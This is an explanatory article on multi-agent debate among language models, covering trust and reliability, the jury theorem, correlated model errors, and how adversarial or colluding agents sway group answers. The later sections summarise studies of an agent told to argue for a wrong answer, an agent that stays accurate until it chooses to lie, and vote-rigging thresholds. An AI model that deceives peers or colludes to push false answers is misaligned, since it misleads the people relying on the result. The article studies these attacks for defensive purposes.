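# Trust and verification among debating AI agents, and why adding more agents does not replace them

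## Debate among language models and the trust it assumes

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A rule then turns the results into a single answer. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on one. An *agent* is one participant in the debate, consisting of a language model, its instructions, and any tools it can use. Its *peers* are the other agents in the same debate. Several agents may run on the same model.

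Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed an early version of debate among language models, hoping to improve reasoning and reduce invented facts. One agent may catch a mistake that another has made. But an agent that reads a peer's answer has to give it some weight, and so does the rule that determines the final answer. Neither starts with any information about which agent knows the subject, which one reports what it believes, or which one has merely persuaded the others. Computer scientists worked on problems of this kind for decades before language models existed, mostly under the headings of trust and reputation. Whether their solutions help here depends on the assumptions behind them.

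### One question through three agents

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of debates that include malicious participants, divides the procedure into three phases: propose, debate and decide. A multiple-choice question from Du and colleagues illustrates all three phases. Each face of a cube is labelled with a positive integer, and each corner with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001. What do the face numbers add up to: 18, 13, 1001 or 31?

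In the propose phase, each agent works alone. In the run that Du and colleagues show, the three agents answered 18, 1001 and 31. A vote at this point would have been a three-way tie.

In the debate phase, the program running the procedure pastes the other two agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. This time all three answered 31. Du and colleagues count the first, solitary answers as round one, so this was round two. Their main experiments also used three agents and two rounds.

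The decide phase was trivial here because all the agents answered 31, so any sensible rule would return 31. The choice of rule matters when the agents still disagree. Zhang and colleagues list the common rules: an equal vote, a separate model that acts as judge, a vote weighted by confidence, and a vote weighted by each agent's past performance.

Anyone can check that the answer, 31, is right. Let the numbers on opposite faces be *a* and *a′*, *b* and *b′*, and *c* and *c′*. Every corner takes one number from each pair, so the eight corner products are the terms you get by expanding (*a* + *a′*)(*b* + *b′*)(*c* + *c′*). That product is 1001, which is 7 × 11 × 13. Each bracket is at least 2, so the brackets must be 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

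The printed run leaves out the reasoning that led two agents to change their minds, but Du and colleagues give the full text of another example, in which two agents count the gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly found 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. The other muddled its algebra and answered 225. After reading its peer's solution, it changed its answer to 560, because it adopted its peer's count of 140 rubies but kept its own misreading of the emeralds. One round later it wrote that it agreed with its peer and gave 595, without showing any calculation. The final answer is correct, but the transcript would look the same if the agent had agreed without checking anything.

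Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn about their own solutions produced longer debates and better final answers. In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which no vote on the first answers could have achieved. The scores, now mostly of historical interest, come from a 2023 ChatGPT model, which got 81.8% on short arithmetic problems with debate, against 69.0% for a majority vote without debate and 67.0% for a single agent.

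Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for producing an answer, as in the cube debate, from debate for oversight. In an oversight debate, models argue in front of a judge who may be unable to produce or check the answer unaided, to help that judge supervise models stronger than itself. Oversight debate is meant to cope with misleading debaters by giving an opponent the job of exposing them. In the cube debate, no agent has that job, and each receives its peers' answers as advice.

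### What a majority vote takes for granted

An equal vote uses no information about the voters. It therefore needs the voters to be of a certain kind.

The agents have to be competent, at least in the sense that more of them choose the right answer than any single wrong one. The cube question has a tempting wrong answer, since 1001 appears in the question. If most agents of some type choose it, adding more agents of that type makes the wrong verdict more likely, a long-established result in voting theory.

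The agents also have to make their mistakes independently. Agents that run on the same underlying model form what Zhang and colleagues call a clone group. They tend to make the same mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues do not count their agreement as independent evidence. Debate further reduces independence, even among different models. If three agents give the same answer in round one, each reached it separately. In round two, each agent has read the other two answers before responding, so the same agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

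Finally, the voters have to report sincerely. A vote counts only what agents submit, so it cannot detect an agent that worked out 31 and submitted 18. A judge model that reads the arguments could do better, but *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research community on autonomous agents, criticizes both methods for the same reason. Both can give an answer without showing which evidence supports it or why the opposing claims lost.

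### Reliability, honesty, influence and verification

People tend to run several questions together when they ask whether to trust an agent. Four terms keep them apart.

*Reliability* is the probability that an agent's answer is correct on a given kind of task. An agent that solves 90 of 100 school mathematics problems has an estimated reliability of 0.9 on school mathematics. That estimate is nearly useless for predicting whether the agent will be right about the anatomy of the salivary glands, the subject of another question in Du and colleagues' debates.

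*Honesty* is agreement between what an agent reports and what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Nobody can directly observe what a language model believes, so researchers compare one kind of output with another and use the comparison as a proxy.

Qian's experiment shows that the agreement models express in a debate can vary widely while their answers stay mostly the same. Committees of two or three current models discussed 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. Before each turn, the model about to speak was told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, models reported strong agreement with the argument they were answering in 70.7 to 96.3% of replies, depending on the mix of models. Under hostile instructions, they did so in 9.5 to 19.3%. Yet in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons, a model's final answer was the one it had chosen at the start.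 So the tone of a debate is poor evidence of what the participants would answer. These stable choices may not amount to beliefs, and Qian does not claim that they do. The models may have kept their answers because the questions had no correct ones, whereas the agents with the cube changed theirs at once, but different models and prompts could also explain the difference.

*Influence* is how much the group's final answer changes when one agent's answer changes. If three agents split 2–1, either member of the majority can reverse the result by switching sides. If they agree 3–0, no single switch in the final vote changes the result. But an agent can also influence the result earlier, during the debate, by changing the answers its peers submit, and the vote count does not show this.

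*Verification* means checking a claim without relying on trust in whoever made it. Factorising 1001 verifies the answer 31, even if the agent that proposed 31 is a known liar. The debate phase is supposed to include some verification, since Du and colleagues ask each agent to check its peers' responses and refine its own, but an agent may be swayed by the message it is checking.

Four small cases, all with the cube, show the terms coming apart.

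Suppose an agent answers 18 and believes it. The agent is wrong but honest, so rewarding sincerity would not change its answer, and a perfect lie detector would not flag it. The mistake also does not show that the agent's reliability is low, since an agent with a reliability of 0.9 gets one question in ten wrong. Multiplying out the brackets would catch the error.

An agent might answer 99 such questions correctly and truthfully, then work out 31 on the hundredth and report 18. Its record would still show 99% accuracy. The agent is highly reliable, but it has lied, and no one could have predicted the lie from its record, because until then an agent waiting for a chance to deceive has the same record as an honest one. Zhang and colleagues test this pattern as one of their attacks.

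Or suppose an agent correctly finds 31, reads two peers who both say 18, and changes its answer to 18. The group loses the right answer because the correct agent had no influence and its peers had too much. Whether the agent is now dishonest depends on whether its peers changed the answer it holds or only the one it submits. If it still holds 31, its vote misreports its position. The case is realistic, since Qian cites earlier experiments in which models dropped correct answers when a debate partner pushed back with invalid arguments.

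In the last case, an agent gives a confident, readable argument for 1001 and both peers adopt its answer, making the vote 3–0 for a wrong answer. The agent has great influence and may be entirely sincere. Anyone who took unanimity as a sign of quality would rate this debate above one that ended 2–1 for 31.

### Trust is not the same as trustworthiness

Research on multi-agent systems, the older field that studies groups of interacting programs, has its own account of trust. Mirsky and colleagues trace one influential version to a 1998 paper by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, in which trust depends on believing that a partner is competent to do the task and willing to cooperate. A partner can have one quality without the other, as a skilled saboteur or a well-meaning but incompetent helper does. Competence is close to reliability as defined above. Willingness covers honesty and a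 bit more, since an agent could be truthful and still decline to help.

Both beliefs are held by the one who trusts. The trusted agent is trustworthy to the extent that those beliefs are true of it. If an agent is right 60% of the time on some kind of question and a peer treats it as right 95% of the time, the peer's trust is high but the agent's trustworthiness is middling, and more trust will not make the agent more accurate. Mirsky and colleagues therefore describe the goal as appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. They also warn that agents that write natural language can produce confidence and warmth independently of any demonstrated competence. The agent that persuaded its peers to accept 1001 received more trust than it deserved, and the one that gave up 31 received less.

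Trust in this sense hardly exists in the basic debate protocol. Du and colleagues used the wording of the prompt to control how far an agent favoured its own output over its peers'. One version asks the agent to use the others' opinions "as additional advice", and another asks it to base its update on them. The designer sets the wording once, and it applies to every peer alike. An agent may still tell good arguments from bad ones when it reads them, but the procedure gives it no separate estimate of which peers are competent and which are willing.

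### The older literature and its critics' complaint

Some researchers in the older field of multi-agent systems think that people now building groups of language models have ignored their work. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper. They use the classical definition of an agent as something that reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative, and behaves socially, meaning that it can reason about other agents' goals and cooperate or compete accordingly. They accept that language models can react and take initiative but doubt that they behave socially, because developers train each model alone to answer users and then assign it a role through prompts. In their view, many supposed multi-agent systems amount to a majority vote.

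La Malfa and colleagues base their case partly on counts of papers. They found 22 works that deal with agents acting at their own times instead of in turn, and mention for comparison a reading list of more than 1,400 articles. Of over 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that the individual agents do not show, only a few defined a way to measure it. These counts support the charge of neglect in those two areas, but they provide little evidence about trust, which La Malfa and colleagues mention only briefly, in a list of things that a good communication standard should handle. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, is more direct, and names trust and reputation among the existing techniques that builders of language-model agents should adopt instead of inventing them again.

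Mirsky and colleagues make the complaint that applies most directly to debate. They object that a fixed number of rounds treats different kinds of disagreement alike and provides no principled stopping point. Disagreement about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation.

La Malfa and colleagues themselves present the opposing view that a central program with a predefined workflow is enough to coordinate language models, so no social training is needed. This seems largely right for the cube debate, where pasting three answers into a prompt requires no theory of negotiation. It is less convincing when the agents come from different companies, because a workflow that controls when agents speak cannot make them sincere.

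Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) respond to the essay by name in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. They accept that it raises real problems, and describe their own programme as complementing it and extending classical theory. They want a new approach because a language model starts with a great deal of prior knowledge, including assumptions about social behaviour, and then adapts to the conversation. The agents in much earlier research on learning in groups started with no prior knowledge. The reply does not rebut the charge of neglecting the older literature, but it disputes whether reading that literature would be enough. This is a fair point, and the critics partly share it. Mirsky and colleagues recommend reputation models and truth-inducing rules, and add that users must check what these assume about agents' interests, information and available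 actions.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, largely agree with La Malfa and colleagues but find the classical concepts still useful for structuring language-model agents. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Multi-Agent Systems*, treat language-model systems as an addition to the classical ones, which remain better where people need guarantees.

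| | Classical multi-agent systems | Language-model systems | Comparison drawn by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | Explicit beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer wrote | Patterns learned in training, steered by prompts, memory and tools | Bădică and colleagues |
| Messages | Structured languages that mark a message as, say, a statement or a request | Ordinary prose, flexible and ambiguous | La Malfa and colleagues |
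| Guarantees | Provable in many cases, given a model of the system and clear objectives | Hard to prove; more flexible across tasks | Wang and colleagues |
| Tasks in which agents earn a reputation | Fairly well-defined interactions | Varied and open-ended, with reliability that depends on the task | Zhang and colleagues |

### What trust research assumed

Most classical work on trust and reputation dealt with settings such as online markets, file-sharing networks and trading software agents, where five assumptions were often reasonable. Anyone applying a method from this work to debate needs to check whether each assumption it relies on still holds.

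A score computed from past behaviour is useful only if the name still belongs to the agent that earned the score. A market trader usually keeps an account for years, whereas the agents in Du and colleagues' debates are copies of one model, started for the debate. Zhang and colleagues need lasting identities and knowledge of which agents share an underlying model, and they state both as assumptions. They argue that a registry could supply that information where someone manages the whole system. An open network offers no such assurance, since an operator could replace the model behind a name without telling anyone.

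**Repeated dealings.** Trust models learn from experience, either the truster's own or what others report, and one encounter provides very little evidence. The two or three rounds of a single debate all concern the same question, so they yield at most one result about each agent. Building a record requires a sequence of questions and somewhere to store the results. The basic protocol has neither, but both would be easy to add, which makes this the least troublesome of the five.

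Reputation usually depends on outcomes that someone can later observe. A buyer finds out whether the parcel came, and researchers running a benchmark hold the answer key. Outside benchmarks, people often hold debates because nobody knows the answer, and Qian's opinion questions have no correct answer. Zhang and colleagues designed their reputation system to run without the answer key. It scores each proposal partly by its agreement with the others, discounting agreement among clones, and partly by a small language model's assessment of its content. This is practical, but it makes an agent's reputation depend partly on what its peers believed, so when they share a mistake, the agent that avoided it can lose standing.

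An agent's past reliability predicts its future reliability only if its behaviour stays stable. Human traders change too, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt minutes apart, and La Malfa and colleagues point out that this happens even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A model's reliability also varies by subject, and its answers change with what its peers have just written. Random variation is harmless when reliability is averaged over many questions. A change of subject is worse, because the average was measured on a different task. The average also fails to predict what an adversary will do if it behaves well until the important question arrives.

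**Goals that incentives can reach.** Much of the older work tries to change behaviour as well as predict it, by rewarding honesty. A seller who cheats loses future sales, and so has a reason not to cheat. Mirsky and colleagues mention rules that make truthful reporting an agent's best choice, provided that the agent has the interests the theory ascribes to it. It is unclear what a bad score would cause a language model to lose if the model is started for one question and then closed down. Bădică and colleagues leave open whether language models have desires at all. Training can reward honest reports, and a company that sells an agent has future sales to protect, so incentives may influence the people behind an agent even where they don't influence the agent itself. Those incentives would take effect only as fast as companies retrain or replace their models, which is much slower than a debate.

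## What adding agents can and cannot fix

Keeping a record on every agent takes time, and changing the incentives of the companies behind the agents takes longer. It would be easier to add agents until the good ones outvoted the bad. A theorem supports this plan if the agents meet the three conditions for a majority vote: competence, independence and sincerity. When all three hold, adding agents can by itself make the majority much more likely to be right.

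### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of equally reliable voters who choose between two options by majority rule. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

Suppose each agent is independently right 70% of the time. A majority vote among three agents is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, for a total of 0.784. For *n* agents with reliability *p*, the probability is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are right. With eleven agents, it is 0.922. The first two extra agents add 8.4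 percentage points, and the next eight add 13.8 between them.

The theorem also runs in reverse. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, three agents score 0.352 and eleven score 0.247.

For questions with more than two options, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a lower bound on the group's accuracy. The bound holds once the number of agents exceeds *K*/Δ², where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the gap between the right answer's probability and the runner-up's. If there are four options, and agents choose the right one 40% of the time and the runner-up 30% of the time, the guarantee requires more than 400 agents. Real groups do well with far fewer, but voting still takes many agents when the top two options are close.

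For language models, the benefit of voting depends heavily on whether "right 70% of the time" describes one question or many. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a particular question correctly and the program runs it eleven separate times, the runs are independent and the majority vote has a 0.922 chance of being right. But a model's reliability is usually an average over a set of questions, some of which it nearly always gets right and some of which it nearly always gets wrong. Voting among copies removes random slips on the first kind and makes the wrong answer even more likely on the second.

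### Agents that share their mistakes

A standard formula from statistics puts a number on lost independence. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means that one agent's mistakes carry no information about the other's and 1 means that they always fail together. If a single agent's score has variance σ², the average score of *n* such agents has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent agents would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

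*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At *r* = 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8 independent ones and a hundred count as 2.0. The limit for a group of any size is 1/*r*, which here is 2.

The formula describes variance, meaning how much the average vote fluctuates, and does not determine how often the majority is right. It treats a very large group of agents with a reliability of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.5 as two voters, but such groups can differ widely in accuracy. If the agents all repeat one source on half the questions, and that source is right 70% of the time, while they work independently on the other half, the group gets 70% of the repeated questions and almost all of the others right, for an accuracy of 85%. If instead every agent is always right on 54% of the questions and has only a 35% chance on each of the rest, average reliability is still 0.7 and the correlation is still 0.5,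 but the group gets nearly all of the hard questions wrong. Its accuracy is then 54%, well below a single agent's 70%.

Correlated errors can make a vote less accurate, but its accuracy still has to be measured. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured both the correlation and the accuracy. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A panel of any size with the same average correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same judges made their errors independently.

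The best single judge scored 71.8% on these questions, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison somewhat favors the single judge, since nobody knows which judge is best until someone has marked the answers. The average judge scored 67.5%, going by Kohli's error rates, so voting gained 4.5 points over choosing a judge at random. A third of the questions came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, and some of the models' shared "errors" on them may be defensible readings.

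Kohli found that when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. A unanimous vote from nine equally accurate but independent judges would be right about 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independence predicts fewer than one. Treating a 9–0 vote as nearly certain to be right therefore underestimates the risk of error by a factor of hundreds.

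Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models scored 0.843 on legal questions, while the best single model scored 0.905. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which model is right.

In that benchmark, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agents that miss the same question do more damage to a vote when they also choose the same wrong answer. If two of five agents are right, the right answer wins when the other three give three different wrong answers, but loses 3–2 when those three agree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases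 in which at least one of them is wrong.

Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.771, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

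Using models from different companies should help a bit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they share a developer or basic architecture, or are similar in size. It also found that more accurate models agree more on their errors. A designer who replaces weak agents with strong ones gets fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are harder to remove by voting.

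Correlated agents can still gain something from voting. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers identified which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. All three used the same underlying model but received different examples or stretches of audio. Individually, they scored 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. Their majority vote scored 87.7%, one point above the best of them. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored 94.3%, a gain of more than seven points.

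### When some agents collude

The remaining premise is that agents vote sincerely. Suppose three of eleven agents agree in advance to vote for the wrong option, while the other eight stay independent, sincere and right 70% of the time. A correct majority then needs six of the eight honest agents to be right. The probability of that is 0.552, compared with 0.922 if all eleven were honest and 0.7 for a single honest agent.

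To see how many colluders a large group can survive, call their share of the group *f*. Honest agents make up the remaining 1 − *f*, and on average a fraction *p* of them vote correctly, so the correct option receives an average share of *p*(1 − *f*) of all votes. In a large group the actual share settles close to this average. The majority is therefore almost certainly right if

*p*(1 − *f*) > 1/2

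and almost certainly wrong if *p*(1 − *f*) is below 1/2. Solving for *f* gives a limit of 1 − 1/(2*p*). At *p* = 0.7 the limit is 2/7, or about 28.6%.

Three colluders in eleven make up 27.3% of the group, just under the limit of 2/7. Tripling that group to 33 agents with nine colluders raises its accuracy only from 0.552 to 0.565. Four colluders in eleven exceed the limit, and tripling that group to 33 agents with twelve colluders lowers its accuracy from 0.329 to 0.198. Above the limit, adding agents in the same proportion helps the colluders, because a larger group reproduces the wrong average more reliably.

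Making honest agents more reliable raises the share of colluders a group can tolerate, but adding more agents does not. If honest agents are right 90% of the time, the limit is 4/9. If they are right 60% of the time, it is only 1/6. In a debate, colluders can also lower the limit without adding to their number, by arguing for their answer. If their arguments reduce the honest agents' reliability from 70% to 60%, the limit drops from 2/7 to 1/6.

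Adding agents works much better if every added agent is honest. With one colluder and honest agents who are each right with probability 0.7, majority-vote accuracy is 0.49 in a group of three, 0.652 in a group of five and 0.850 in a group of eleven. But a designer who can guarantee that every new agent is honest has already solved most of the problem. In an open debate, anyone who wants the wrong answer can add agents too, which is a reason to limit how many votes a group of clones can cast.

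The limit of 2/7 also assumes that every vote counts equally. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, 2025) describes a system that weights each agent's contribution by a score learned from its earlier contributions, and reports that the system remained effective even when adversarial agents were in the majority. This is compatible with the calculation, because the outcome of a weighted vote depends on the colluders' share of the weight rather than their share of the agents. The protection therefore depends on how well the scores identify unreliable agents.

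### What one adversary does to a debate

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, tested debates among three agents, one of them an adversary instructed to argue for a given wrong answer and never abandon it. The agents debated each question for three rounds, counting their first answers as a round. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; MedMCQA, which is drawn from medical entrance exams; and a legal task built on Supreme Court cases. The researchers sampled 100 questions from each and ran the test five times.

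Amayuelas and colleagues report that the adversary reduced the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. Some loss would have occurred without any persuasion. One colluder in three already exceeds the limit for honest agents with a reliability of 0.7, and the colluder's wrong vote alone lowers such a group's accuracy from 0.784 to 0.49. The change between the first vote and the last is a better measure of persuasion, because the adversary's wrong vote counts in both. They found the following changes, in percentage points.

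| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Legal task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

GPT-4o's agents agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start on all four tasks, while agreement rose on every task for the other four models. Against a strengthened version of the adversary, however, GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points on TruthfulQA became a loss of 5.0, and GPT-3.5's loss grew from 25.6 points to 32.4.

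The researchers then varied the number of rounds from one to nine, with three agents on TruthfulQA. Additional rounds did not help the groups recover. Honest agents that switched to the wrong answer tended to keep it, so longer discussion mostly gave agents more time to be persuaded.

Adding honest agents let the group outvote an adversary more often, but it did not make the agents any harder to persuade. With two agents, one of them adversarial, accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy improved as the group grew to six, as expected from voting alone when a single adversary's share of the vote falls from 1/2 to 1/6. But accuracy still dropped over the rounds, by a similar proportion at each group size. A larger network may dilute a stubborn agent's influence on its peers, but there was little sign of this at these sizes. Warning the agents that an adversary might be present helped with most models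 but not all.

In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues report a very similar range for the loss of accuracy caused by one persuasive agent, 10–40%. Agreement on wrong answers also rose by more than 30%. They conclude that extra agents, extra rounds and simple defensive prompts do not "reliably mitigate" the problem. However, Amayuelas and colleagues found that more agents raised final accuracy, so adding agents is not useless against a lone adversary.

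It is unclear whether current models would do as badly. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 tests, was by far the most resistant, and today's leading models are far more capable. But the adversary could also be a stronger model, and in those tests improving the adversary turned GPT-4o's gain on TruthfulQA into a loss.

### Debate against a plain vote

Debate could improve accuracy because several agents answer the question, or because they discuss it. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing a majority vote taken before any discussion with one taken afterwards. They tested five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and judgments about which chatbot replies people prefer.

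With a small Qwen model (Qwen2.5-7B), a single agent averaged 72.1% and a vote without debate averaged 76.9%. When the agents debated before voting, the average was 73.8% after two rounds, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five, and the last two were below the single agent's. With a small Llama model, the vote's average also fell with debate, from 72.4% without it to 69.3% after two rounds and 67.6% after five, but it stayed above the single agent's 62.0%. In these runs, every agent read every other agent's answers. Letting each agent read only some of them changed the averages slightly, but they remained below those of the vote without debate.

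The comparison favored debate by giving it more model calls. A plain vote among five agents takes five calls. Choi and colleagues count only the rounds after the first answers, so two rounds of debate take fifteen calls and five rounds take thirty, and the prompts in those rounds are longer because they include the peers' answers. If the vote had the same number of calls as two rounds of debate, it could draw fifteen answers. That should widen the vote's lead on questions where the model's most common answer is right. On questions where that answer is wrong, the extra votes would make the vote less accurate, and debate could do better if it corrected the shared mistake.

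Some results did favour debate. On professional medicine, the Qwen model scored 79.4% with a plain vote and between 80.5% and 81.6% after most kinds of debate. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the vote scored 82.4% on the medical questions, and debate in which all the agents read one another's answers scored 84.2%. With a larger Qwen model, the two methods scored almost the same on the two benchmarks tested. Du and colleagues' arithmetic results had also favoured debate, but in Choi and colleagues' Qwen runs, the plain vote scored 99% on arithmetic and debate scored 76% after two rounds.

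Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is like an urn of balls. If seven balls are for the right answer and three are for the wrong one, the agent answers correctly 70% of the time. The agent then reads five answers, its own and four from agents equally likely to be right, and adds a matching ball for each. On average, 3.5 of the new balls are for the right answer, which makes 10.5 out of 15, still 70%. A single debate may move the agent towards or away from the truth, but its expected belief doesn't change, a property that makes the process a martingale.

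The model assumes that agents only count their peers' answers. An agent that could tell a sound argument from a faulty one would give the sound one more weight, and its expected belief in the correct answer would rise. The theorem therefore shows only that debate does not improve average accuracy when agents treat arguments as votes. Measured accuracy per agent stayed roughly flat over the rounds, which suggests that these small models were doing something close to that.

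A group's score can drop after a debate even if its average agent is as accurate as before. This is probably because agents read one another's answers and their errors become less independent, so voting cancels fewer of them. Lost independence doesn't explain everything, because on arithmetic the Qwen group ended at 67%, while a single agent scored 81%.

Choi and colleagues tested how much a better debate could achieve by making any agent that gave a correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. This method is impractical because it needs the answer key, but it suggests that a perfect check on answers would have raised accuracy five to seven points above the plain vote. They also tried protecting answers that matched the majority, which requires no key. This raised debate accuracy to about 76%, slightly below the vote without debate.

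In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran a similar comparison with three agents and two rounds of debate, using both mixed and uniform groups. The uniform groups show the effect of replacing one agent with three copies of it. Each cell below gives the percentage scores of one agent, a vote among three, and the same three after debate, in that order. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

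| Model | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 → 75.6 → 74.8 | 82.6 → 81.4 → 82.2 | 93.2 → 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0 → 63.0 → 58.6 | 55.6 → 61.6 → 57.8 | 76.4 → 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6 → 44.4 → 39.4 | 34.0 → 33.6 → 24.4 | 34.2 → 43.6 → 46.4 |

Voting among three copies of Llama raised its score on school mathematics a lot. If the copies made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 86% of the time on two-option questions. They scored 87.6%, so most of Llama's errors there were probably random. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, gained almost nothing from voting. Independent errors would have raised its score from 93% to nearly 99%, but it reached only 94.0%. Most of its remaining mistakes were ones it made every time, so another copy could not correct them.

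Debate then undid much of what voting had gained for Llama. On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the score of every group Wynn and colleagues tested, uniform or mixed, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. The worst result in the study was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Even a group of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent scored slightly lower after debate on all three tasks, although with 100 questions per run, some of these smaller losses are within sampling noise.

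The researchers traced the damage to agents that started with correct answers and then changed them. Among answers that changed, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when no peer shared it. When the researchers told the agents that each correct answer would earn a payoff and that their goal was to maximise it, the agents gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This is limited evidence that writing incentives into a prompt won't make agents keep their correct answers.

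### Where more or more varied agents helped

Groups sometimes improve on their members, as some of the evidence above shows. One well-established technique is to sample several answers from a single model and take the most common. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes the gains as reliable and notes that accuracy grows with the number of answers sampled. This fits the jury theorem applied to one question at a time, and the technique works as long as the model's most common answer is the right one.

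Variety can also help. In *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025), a combination of different small models beat much larger ones at detecting emotions in text. The ensemble weighted its members' votes by confidence and credibility, so the result supports combining diversity with a way to distinguish between members more than it supports simply adding voters. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, a group with one agent from each of the three models also improved through debate on two tasks, from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on school mathematics.

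The best case for debate itself comes from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Agents were given logic puzzles and had to work out from the characters' statements who was a knight (always tells the truth), a knave (always lies) or a spy (may do either). Three different models each proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers after each discussion.

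The groups solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69% after it. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. A stronger model broke ties in the final vote, which might have inflated the group scores, but that cannot explain the individual agents' improvement from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles. Choi and colleagues' urn model rules out a gain of that size on average, so these agents must have been doing something besides counting how many others gave each answer.

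The form of the task probably explains part of the difference. An agent can check a proposed solution to such a puzzle against each statement and find any contradiction. Going character by character also made the agents reason much more than they had for their first proposals. Wu and colleagues did not give a single agent the same amount of extra work, so the gain combines the benefits of hearing from peers and thinking for longer.

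Their results on group size need similar care, because the larger teams were formed by adding the strongest agent available as a fourth member. These teams did clearly better than teams of three in a statistical analysis of 745 debates. The analysis also found that a team's accuracy before the debate was the best predictor of its accuracy afterwards, and that a second full pass through the discussion made no significant difference. Mixing different models gave modest gains when the team included strong ones, but could not make a team of only weak agents perform well.

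A team's final score benefited most when the majority was wrong and an agent in that majority changed to the right answer, but this was rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash made that correction in 34% of the cases in which it started in a wrong majority, and GPT-5 mini in 30%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in under 4% of such cases in one of the teams. Adding another agent like Flash-Lite would mostly have added a vote for the answer the majority already held.

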